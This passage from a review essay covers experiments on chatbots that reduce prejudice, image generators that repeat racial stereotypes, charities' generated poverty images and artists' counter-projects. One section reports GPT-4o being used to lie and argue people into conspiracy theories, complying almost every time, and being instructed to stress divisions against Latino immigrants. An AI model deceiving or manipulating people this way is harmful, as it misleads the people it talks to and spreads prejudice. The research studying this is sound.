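In the third experiment, also in the UK, the researchers measured attitudes only after the conversation, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Support was 7.7 points higher after role-play than after the chat about pets. Two weeks later, support was 5.9 points higher and endorsement of refugee policies was 9.6 points higher, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Bashardoust and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 200 people in each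 group for a reliable answer, roughly twice as many as they had.

### Talking to a simulated opponent

Meeting members of another group often reduces prejudice, but many people avoid such meetings. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, replaced the other person with a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the opposing US political party. People disliked the idea of talking to the bot less than the idea of talking to a human opponent. Three minutes with the bot seemed about as unpleasant to them as five minutes of thinking about their own death, while three minutes with a human opponent seemed as unpleasant as almost ten minutes of it.

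In one study, 500 Democrats and Republicans talked about environmental policy for ten minutes with a chatbot built to reduce prejudice. Their warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100, but the study had no control group. In a separate experiment with 679 Democrats, those who talked to a simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 on average, compared with 17 for control participants, who chatted about pets or played Space Invaders. In another experiment, the effect on warmth fell from d = 0.46 just after the conversation to 0.05 a week later, which was not significant.

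Contact between people seems to work mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy. Simulated contact may work more by correcting false beliefs. For example, Democrats had thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. The bots differed from the pet chatbot most in how often they contradicted such expectations, and less in how friendly or empathic they were. That makes simulated contact more like Rabb and colleagues' debunking than like deep canvassing.

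Facts can work when a negative view depends on a specific false claim. Facts had little effect on UK attitudes to refugees, which may depend more on values and a sense of threat, but in Kenya they worked about as well as empathy. The effect sizes don't show which method works best, because it is probably easier to change someone's belief in a theory they have just discussed than their feelings about a whole group.

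### Are participants just being polite?

Participants may give tolerant answers because they guess that the researchers want them. Rabb and colleagues included the warning message partly to test this, since it made the purpose obvious without offering evidence. The warning lowered belief by only about 4 points compared with the control group, and the debunking conversation lowered it by a further 9. This answers the objection well, though several rounds of polite argument may put more pressure on a person than one message. The objection applies more strongly to the trial on transgender rights, because its control group had no conversation to suggest what the researchers wanted.

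Behaviour is harder to fake than stated attitudes, but the evidence on it is mixed. In one experiment, partisans had to choose between a real conversation with someone from the other party and three minutes of thinking about death, and then do what they had chosen. Among those who had first spent five minutes with a simulated political opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about pets.

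In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), 658 White US adults talked to GPT-4o. In one version of the conversation, the model presented Latino immigrants as fellow Americans, and in another as both Latino and American. People in these two groups were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf than other participants, but the conversations had no significant direct effect on what they did.

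### Would prejudiced people use one?

The participants were paid volunteers, who may have been more open-minded than the people such a chatbot most needs to reach. The UK participants in the refugee experiments, for instance, leaned slightly left. Rabb and colleagues partly answer this objection by recruiting only people who believed an antisemitic theory, about half of those they surveyed. But the conversation had less effect on the quarter of participants who believed such theories most strongly. On transgender rights, people who cared most about purity, loyalty or authority changed their views less than others.

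None of these trials shows that people would start such a conversation without being asked. Rabb and colleagues suggest building debunking chatbots into search engines and social media, or having someone a believer trusts recommend them. They also warn that believers might see the chatbots as part of the conspiracy.

### Who speaks for the group?

A model playing a member of a minority could present a caricature. Even the simulated partisans gave more extreme answers than real ones. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly consumption, the Republican bot averaged 3.1, compared with 3.7 for real Republicans, and the Democratic bot averaged 4.6, compared with 4.1 for real Democrats.

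Lira Luttges and colleagues reply that a guide needs only to be less wrong than the learner. This argument holds for Democrats, whose picture of Republicans was less accurate than the bot's. It is weaker for Republicans, whose average estimate of Democrats seems to have been more accurate than the bot's answers. Republicans' estimates also became more accurate, but that result comes from the study without a control group.

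The risk is greater for a group that listeners know only through stereotypes, because language models also stereotype the characters they invent. One remedy is to base the chatbot on what real members of the group have said, which can prevent invented opinions. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that spoke for Chinese students in Japan, using a discussion the students had held among themselves. Japanese students worked on a shared task with either the agent or a document containing the same material. The agent had no statistically significant advantage over the document. The Japanese students also found it hard to see the individuals behind the agent's collective voice, so a chatbot based on real statements can still make a varied group sound like one person.

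### The same method can spread prejudice

A model that can argue people out of a false belief may also be able to argue them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o was allowed to lie and argued either for the theory or against it. With the standard model, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Removing the model's safeguards made no significant difference, because the standard version already complied almost every time. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against.

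When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its attempts to promote the theories raised belief in them by only 4.6 points, while its debunking remained about as effective. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

These protections depend on whoever runs the chatbot. Someone who wants to spread prejudice can leave out the instruction to be accurate and choose a model that complies. Accuracy is also less of a safeguard when persuasion works through stories, since a true account of one crime by an immigrant could increase hostility. Jeboda and colleagues included a version in which they instructed GPT-4o to stress cultural boundaries between Americans and Latino immigrants, and the transcripts confirm that it did. Participants whose own words came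 to resemble that message more closely were less willing to act on immigrants' behalf, though this is only a correlation.

Even a well-meant chatbot promotes the aims of whoever wrote its instructions. The trials on immigration, transgender rights and refugees all counted support for particular policies or laws as a success. But people can oppose a refugee policy because of its cost without disliking refugees, and a chatbot that changes their minds is engaged in political campaigning. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that their technique could serve undemocratic goals or increase prejudice against other groups.

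Rabb and colleagues suggest being open about a chatbot's goals and instructions, mainly so that people who believe in conspiracies don't think it is part of one. Openness would also let people decline a conversation designed to change their minds, although the most prejudiced people might be the most likely to decline.

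## Health researchers and artists who turn image generators against stereotypes

Some health researchers and artists have tried to make image generators contradict stereotypes, because a single picture can reach many people, while a chatbot has to persuade them one conversation at a time. A familiar stereotype in global health, a field largely concerned with disease in poorer countries, is the "white saviour", a white doctor or volunteer who rescues suffering Black children.

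In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist then at Oxford, worked with the sociologist Patricia Kingori and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens, and asked Midjourney for images that reversed the stereotype of white doctors helping Black children. They published the results that August in The Lancet Global Health as *Reflections before the storm*. According to Oxford's Ethox Centre, one of their prompts was "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism". The picture the centre reproduces for that prompt shows a white doctor helping Black children.

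The team used Midjourney 5.1, which was then only a few months old. Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports the counts:

| Request | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black African doctors caring for white children | More than 350 | Children almost always Black; doctor white in about 22 |
| An HIV patient receiving care | 150 | 148 Black patients, 2 white |
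| Traditional African healers helping white children | 152 | 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints; one showed a Black healer with a white child |

In that one picture, the white child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces, which Alenichev called a caricature of African dress.

Midjourney could draw Black African doctors or suffering white children when the prompt asked for only one. When the prompt asked for both, the doctor was white in only about 6% of the pictures, and nearly all the failures were children drawn as Black. The counts are therefore better evidence that the model linked Black children with needing care than that it linked white doctors with giving it. The HIV prompt named no race, but 148 out of 150 patients were Black. About two thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so mostly Black patients would be unsurprising, but the proportion in the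 pictures was well above that share.

Alenichev did not present this as a rigorous study, and a technical fault could explain part of the result. When a prompt describes two people, image generators often attach a description to the wrong person. If the generator applied "Black African" to the children instead of only to the doctor, the children would appear Black even without a stereotype. Ruling this out would require testing the reverse prompt, a white doctor treating Black children, which the 2023 counts don't include.

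Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, made this kind of comparison for other scenes. For each scene, they wrote a neutral prompt, a prompt that asked for a stereotype and a prompt that asked for its opposite. With neutral prompts, 52% of the pictures from Qwen-Image showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. In the scenes where this default was strongest, the model fulfilled 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite, and 31% of the pictures meant to show the opposite showed the stereotype instead. Misplaced descriptions alone would affect both kinds of request, so most of the gap probably comes from what the model learned about the groups.

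A success rate of 54% is much better than Midjourney's in 2023, but the models and scenes differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress. Image generators have mostly failed in tests closer to the original too. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a prompt about a doctor from Ghana talking with a child in an Oslo cancer ward. Midjourney, Kandinsky and Adobe Firefly made 16 pictures each, and none showed a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. Although the prompt named places rather than races, one would expect at least a few such pairs.

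Alenichev repeated the experiment on Midjourney and presented the results at a panel in February 2026. Reda Sadki, a panelist who leads an AI programme at the Geneva Learning Foundation, describes them on redasadki.me. A simple prompt still failed to produce a Black doctor with white children. A complex one eventually did, but as Alenichev made further versions of the picture, the doctor became white and the children became Black. Sadki gives no counts and doesn't name the version of Midjourney.

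Even a weak default could produce this drift. Suppose each new version has a 10% chance of restoring the usual roles, and a picture that has reverted never changes back. After ten rounds, about 65% of the pictures (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would have reverted. An artist who refines a picture step by step therefore has to check each version.

The same team also found that Midjourney reversed roles without being prompted to. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) reports that they ran the prompt "British slave trader" 100 times, and 96 of the pictures showed Black people as the traders. The figure was 81 for "British slave owner". A picture of King Leopold II of Belgium, whose rule over the Congo killed huge numbers of people, showed a Black man with the king's beard.

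These pictures resemble the Black German soldiers from Google's generator, though Google had tuned its product for diversity and nothing similar is known about Midjourney. A simpler explanation is that most pictures captioned "slave" show Black people, and the model applied that link to everyone in the scene. If so, the model repeats whichever association is strongest rather than following a fixed rule that puts white people on top, and the result can demean people in either role. Alenichev and co-authors worry that someone who wants to blame Africans for slavery would welcome such pictures. They also note that Midjourney refused prompts that hinted at nudity but produced these pictures.

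### Charities' generated pictures of poverty

Meanwhile, aid agencies had begun to generate the kind of images of suffering Black children that these researchers were trying to get rid of. A World Health Organization (WHO) account for tobacco control shared a picture of a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". WHO confirmed that it had used Midjourney and, according to Michigan Public, said it had wanted to avoid exposing real children to tobacco or stigmatising them with talk of starvation. It added that most of the campaign's pictures showed real farmers, and it agreed with Alenichev that generated pictures can spread stereotypes.

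Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, name Amnesty International, Plan International and Charity Right as other users of image generators and list the practical attractions. Hiring a photographer can cost thousands of dollars and take several days to arrange, while generating a picture takes minutes. Nobody has to travel, negotiate copyright or get consent from subjects, and no vulnerable person's identity is at risk.

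A Guardian investigation drew wide attention to the practice in October 2025. It found that aid agencies were increasingly using generated pictures of extreme poverty, children and survivors of sexual violence, according to Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026). "Poverty porn" is an older term for pictures that exploit suffering to win attention or donations. Alenichev calls the generated kind "poverty porn 2.0" and told the newspaper that organisations choose it because it's cheap and they don't have to bother with consent, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025). Stock photo sites also sell such pictures. The head of Freepik, one of these sites, said that customers create the demand and that policing it isn't the platform's responsibility.

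Charities have had a stronger financial reason to use AI-generated images since governments cut aid. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, points to cuts to the British aid budget and the near-elimination of the US aid agency USAID, which have left charities of all sizes short of funds. At the February 2026 panel, Alenichev said that small organisations use generated pictures because they lack money. Large organisations can afford to refuse on ethical grounds, but much of what the generators learned came from these organisations' own old photographs. "They polluted the datasets that other small organizations are forced to use," he said.

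It is hard to tell how common the practice is. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering* (2025) found most humanitarian organisations still reluctant to adopt it. Bracegirdle's *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* (2026) reports regular use, especially by smaller charities. Bracegirdle founded a film agency that works on charity storytelling, so she has some commercial interest in the answer.

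The most detailed count is in the University of East Anglia's March 2026 report *Artificial Authenticity*, which analysed 171 generated pictures from 17 organisations. Poverty was the most common theme (51 pictures), followed by the environment (35) and human rights (32). Nearly 70% looked like photographs. The organisations had labelled 85% of the pictures as AI-generated, which seems to contradict Bracegirdle's title. But unlabelled pictures are harder to find, so the collection probably contains too few of them.

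The same study examined more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 concerned the ethics or authenticity of AI, 122 criticised the quality of the pictures, and only 80 engaged with the cause. Labels did not prevent a backlash. The researchers, David Girling and Deborah Adesina, conclude that generated pictures draw attention away from the cause and put trust at risk. The first conclusion is plausible, but they had no matching set of comments on real photographs, which also attract comments unrelated to the cause. The comments also can't show whether anyone gave less money.

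The agencies' best reason is that a child who doesn't exist can't suffer from being photographed. Benest replies that the picture still objectifies the people it represents. This seems right about harm that comes from how a group is depicted, since viewers will form an impression of poor Black children whether or not the child is real. A drawing, or a photograph that hides the face, would also protect a child's privacy, without repeating the stereotype in such a convincing form.

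Some charities have used image generators with the people they depict. Benest praises a Breast Cancer Now project in which women with incurable cancer imagined their lives with more time, and the charity generated pictures of those futures. The East Anglia report similarly recommends that communities help write the prompts and approve the results.

### Changing the prompt, the data or the product

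The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua wanted pictures of elegant elderly Africans on fashion runways. He asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway" and a "fashionable looking Nigerian man wearing African prints", but the men it drew looked poor and tattered. Midjourney also accepts pictures as part of a prompt, so Afegbua added about 40, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, after altering some of the faces and bodies in Photoshop.

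The Ethics Lab's *Can generative AI shift power?* reports on an August 2023 discussion in which Afegbua told Alenichev that he sometimes exported Midjourney's pictures, redrew parts of them by hand and uploaded them again for another round. His final pictures show older people in rich fabrics striding down a catwalk. They went viral, and Ruth E. Carter, who won an Oscar for the costumes in *Black Panther*, praised them on Instagram.

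Afegbua changed only what he gave the model, so anyone who typed his first prompts would still have got the tattered men. The Milwaukee Independent had similar difficulty in March 2025, when it used ChatGPT to make a dignified portrait of Ezekiel Gillespie, a Black civil rights leader from Wisconsin. It concluded that such systems can't accurately portray marginalised people without a lot of human help.

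A published series might still influence later models, since developers collect training pictures from the web. In a 2023 NPR article carried by Michigan Public, the Ugandan entrepreneur Teddy Ruge said that Africans should aim at "overwhelming the databases" with pictures of themselves. In a collection the size of LAION-400M, 100 new pictures would be only one in four million. But if the collection held only 50 pictures of elderly African models, another 100 would triple that number. Activists' pictures should have the most influence on subjects that rarely appear in the collection, provided that captions identify the subject and filters don't remove the pictures.

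The American artist Stephanie Dinkins works on the data instead. In a 2023 interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, she described an app that collects people's photographs and stories and turns them into data that she and others can use. She began by asking how to make AI systems recognise people whose data companies extract but who have no control over it. Her residency project was called "Binary Calculations are Inadequate to Assess Us: Data Commons". A commons is something that a community holds and uses together. Unlike the people pictured in LAION-400M, who did not choose the captions on their pictures, people who contribute to such a collection can decide which parts of their lives matter.

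Dinkins also criticises companies' fixes. She calls some content rules "a giant ax", because banning every use of a racist word also stops a model from discussing the word's history. She argues that criticism alone won't change the systems, so people who lack representation in them should use and reshape them now. The interview describes the app as a work in progress and reports no results from it.

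Erin Reddick, the founder of ChatBlackGPT, launched the chatbot on 19 June 2024, the US holiday that marks the end of slavery. CRN's *Is ChatBlackGPT The Answer To GenAI Bias?* reports that it began as a plugin for OpenAI's service and aims to amplify Black voices and experiences. A chatbot of this kind can add sources, instructions and a point of view to a general model without retraining it. If ChatBlackGPT still relies on OpenAI's model, it could inherit that model's covert bias against African American English. A paired test could check this, but the CRN article doesn't mention any tests.

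The evidence for all three projects consists of attention, awards and stated aims. Dinkins won the first LG Guggenheim Award in 2023, and Afegbua's pictures reached a large audience, but neither shows that anyone changed their mind about Black people or old age. Controlled experiments with counter-stereotypical pictures give some hope, though they mostly measured participants' estimates a few minutes after they saw the pictures.

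### The case against using these tools for activism

Several critics doubt that a commercial generator can serve this purpose at all. Their claims combine into an argument:

1. Generators learn from an archive that already ranks people.
2. A prompt can only recombine what is in that archive.
3. Using a generator benefits the company that owns it.
4. Activism through generators therefore repeats the ranking and enriches those who profit from it.

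Ample evidence shows that the archive is unequal. A January 2023 study in The Lancet Global Health examined roughly 1,000 photographs from the World Bank and other organisations and criticised them for showing vulnerable-looking Black children or taking African people out of context. Alenichev and colleagues cite an analysis of 50 films from across a century, which depicted Africa mainly as wilderness without towns, exotic colonial cities, or cities full of poverty and violence. One of Midjourney's pictures for "doctors help children in Africa" showed an elephant supervising the children. The researchers argue that nobody should treat that picture as a mere glitch after a hundred years of such films.

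The claim about recombination is less convincing. A collage can have a meaning that none of its parts had, and Afegbua's results contradict the stereotype even though he made them with Midjourney. His own photographs added material the model may never have been trained on. But the claim does identify a practical difficulty. At the rates Dai and colleagues measured for the strongest stereotypes, a user needs about 1.03 attempts on average to get a picture that follows the stereotype and 1.85 to get one that contradicts it. A Midjourney user in 2023 would have needed hundreds of attempts to get a Black doctor with a white patient, so for some scenes the critics were right in practice.

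*When a black viking meets a black slave trader* notes that corporations in rich countries own most of the tools. It predicts that African developers and artists will build better ones, but doubts that this can undo centuries of exploitation. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* (2025) attributes unequal pictures in Stable Diffusion partly to a pursuit of profit that overlooks social justice. An activist who pays for Midjourney helps fund it, and a viral series is good advertising, but the company's gain doesn't cancel what viewers gain, just as a printer's profit doesn't make a protest poster useless. The objection to using these tools is strongest when a company cites such art as proof that its product needs no correction.

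The conclusion is therefore too strong, but Alenichev and colleagues also draw a more modest one. They fear that better data and algorithms would offer only short-term comfort and hide the abusive photographs that the models learned from. They would rather see money go to local photojournalists. In a separate article on redasadki.me, Sadki argues that the cause is the sector's colonial attitudes, not the software, and that organisations shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming a program. Alenichev partly agreed at the 2026 panel. He said that for decades agencies have sent photographers written briefs, often in "quite charged language", that produced the same pictures of suffering. He asked why, if charities must publish their prompts, they shouldn't also publish their briefs.

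### Why richer categories may not be enough

Another objection would apply even to a perfectly balanced archive. In *Digital Griots, Wampum Codes, and Choreo-Robotics* (2024), Michele Elam, a humanities professor at Stanford, argues that AI systems treat race as a fixed feature of the body, much as nineteenth-century race science did. Adding categories only makes this classification finer. Elam draws on the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who use "racial formation" for the process by which societies create, change and abolish racial categories. On this view, race gets its meaning from how people and institutions use it, so no collection of faces can represent it.

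Elam's clearest example is Generated Photos, a company that sells pictures of invented people. Customers choose hair, eyes and other features from menus, including an "ethnic" menu that offers an eyelid fold common in East Asia. The choices all look equal on screen, which hides why a business might choose a lighter face. The company also trained its software on real people's pictures without asking or paying them. Elam then recounts how a consultant showed members of a corporate board that AI could replace the white model in an advert with a Black woman if their company wanted to go "exotic". Debra Lee, a Black member of the board, objected that this made white people the standard and Black people the exception.

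The same criticism applies to generators redesigned for balance. SDXL-Inc, for instance, picks one of six racial groups at random and draws a face to match. This can put a Black woman among the pictured doctors, but race is still only an instruction about how she looks, so the picture can't show how race affects who becomes a doctor.

Elam argues persuasively that balanced faces don't amount to justice, but racial categories can still be useful. She herself notes that US census data on race has helped to distribute funds and document civil rights violations. The hiring audits also relied on crude groups of names to find that some models penalised Black men. Elam proposes asking what purpose race serves in a given setting. By that standard, a category that helps to detect unequal treatment is easier to defend than one offered in a menu for choosing a face.

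Activists can't fully avoid generalising either. The Ethics Lab notes that "Black African" is itself a generalisation, and that someone who types it expects to recognise something African in the result. It asks whether the problem is generalising itself or what the generalisation contains. Afegbua's pictures of elegant elders on a runway suggest that the content matters a great deal. They are also a selective view of old age in Nigeria, but they don't present the elders as inferior to the viewer.

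### Chosen archives, cheap reach and exposure

Elam's own answer is art made with different data and for a different purpose. Rashaad Newsome created *Being*, a virtual robot that talks, dances and leads workshops, and calls it a digital griot, after West Africa's traditional storytellers. Newsome trained it on African American English and on vogue, a dance style from Black queer communities, using both live performance and archive recordings. Its head is modeled on a mask of the Chokwe people of central Africa. *Being* may turn away from a question as if bored, which Elam reads as a refusal of the servant's role that people usually give to robots.

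Newsome addressed the premise about the archive by choosing what *Being* would learn from. Because general collections contain so little African American English, a deliberate selection can make a large difference. But it also limits what the system can do and makes the result depend on the selector's taste. A dataset of vogue dancing, for example, represents one Black community much better than others.

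Elam argues that art may take effect slowly and in ways that quantitative measures don't capture. This is a fair objection to judging *Being* by a test given straight after a workshop, but it also means no result could count against the claim. Newsome has since released a version of *Being* as a therapy app for Black people who experience racism, and that version can be judged by whether its users feel better.

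Low cost is another argument for using these tools. The Ethics Lab notes that Afegbua worked from Lagos and that the price of the software didn't stop him. A fashion shoot with elderly models would have needed clothes, a crew and a venue. However, the low price helps everyone who wants a picture, and poverty scenes take far less work for the same subscription because the model already tends to produce them. Afegbua also had to supply 40 pictures and a professional's skill with Photoshop.

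The reversed-role experiment shows that image generators can also be useful when they don't produce the desired picture. Its failures made a hidden association visible to people who would never read a table of bias scores. This kind of work can succeed with a biased commercial tool, and public criticism of the product seems worth a few months of access fees to its owner. The risk is that viewers will see the pictures without the explanation. Alenichev and co-authors at first withheld their pictures of Black slave traders because the content was so charged, and later published them in an article about what was wrong with them.

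### The race people attribute to AI

Projects such as ChatBlackGPT and *Being* openly associate an AI system with Black people, and users may bring their prejudices to it. If people imagine AI as white by default and think a system trained on Black or Latino people's data is less intelligent, such a project would start at a disadvantage however well it worked.

*Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people played Pig Chase with an AI agent. Two players do best in this game by cooperating, but each can also play safe alone. The researchers varied which racial group's data participants believed the agent had learned from, then asked them about their strategies and how intelligent the agent seemed. Participants' own demographic group had a statistically significant effect on how they played. Because that finding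 concerns differences between players, it doesn't by itself establish that people in general cooperate less with an agent they think of as Black.

The psychologists Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz plan a more direct test, described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes*. Their survey experiments will test whether people see AI as white, and whether this is related to how much they trust it, how neutral they think it is and how fair they find its decisions. A link between whiteness and neutrality would matter especially for hiring software, because people might question a biased recommendation less if they thought the software was neutral.

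Research on robots suggests that such results may not hold in everyday use. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 Americans chose colours for robots based on the robots' jobs. New studies suggest that people project human racial biases onto humanoid robots, but researchers disagree about whether those biases persist outside the laboratory. Someone who has used a chatbot for months can judge it by its answers, but a participant who has just met an agent may know little about it beyond what the researchers said about its data.
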